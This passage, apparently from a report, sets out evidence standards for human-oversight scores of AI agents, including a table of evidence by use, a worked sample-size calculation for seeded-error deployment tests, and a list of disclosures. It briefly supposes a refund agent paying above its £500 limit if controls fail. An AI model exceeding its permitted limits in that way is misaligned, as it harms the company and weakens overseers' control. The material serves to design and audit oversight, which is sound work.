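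Decisions that could do more harm if wrong should require more evidence. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) tie the amount of evidence required for an AI agent in drug development to its autonomy, its transparency, how easily people can reverse its actions and what could happen to patients. They assess the basic risk before counting any benefit from human review, then validate the review as part of the whole workflow. They also consider what the agent could do if its controls failed. For example, if the refund agent is allowed to pay up to £500 but its bank login would allow any amount, its basic risk includes payments above £500.

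For oversight scores, the following minimum requirements seem reasonable:

| Use | Minimum evidence | What the score can then support |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A written definition, and a pilot in which people explain their answers or decisions | Ideas to test |
| Comparing designs | Random assignment, equivalent cases, hits and false alarms, and a margin of error smaller than the difference that matters | Choosing between those designs for similar people and tasks |
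| Monitoring | Fixed definitions, exposure data, regular audits of accepted and overridden outputs, and a known rate of false alerts | Deciding when to investigate |
| Deployment gate | Realistic seeded errors in ordinary work, the real stop procedure, evidence that links the score to harm, overlap with other safeguards, an outside assessor and an expiry date | Releasing a particular version for a particular use |

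A company should base the pass mark for a deployment gate on the harm it is willing to accept. If 1,000 harmful errors reach operators each year and the company will tolerate 20 getting through, operators must miss no more than 2%. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to catch 149 seeded errors in a row, but even a team that misses only 1% would pass that test just 22% of the time or so. A test with about 900 errors that allows up to 11 misses gives the same confidence, and the team that misses 1% would pass it about 80% of the time. If the company can't run a test that large, it should limit what the agent may do until it has the evidence, such as by capping refunds at £50.

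No published pass mark can replace this calculation yet. *Beyond AI Literacy* found no evidence that validates cut-offs for competent AI use at work. It proposes rules under which a high score on one skill can't make up for failing another, but presents them as designs that still need validation.

Anyone who publishes an oversight score in support of a safety claim should disclose at least:

- the exact claim, and the decision that the score is meant to support;
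- who took part, when, and with which versions of the AI and the interface;
- how many errors they faced, how the testers chose those errors, and whether participants knew about the test;
- hits, false alarms and harm prevented, with margins of error;
- which errors other safeguards also miss;
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and what outside assessors could not see;
- the pass mark, the date when the company set it, and any earlier tests that it failed.

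The last item matters because a company that repeats a test until it passes can get a good score by luck. If it has a 20% chance of passing any one test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.
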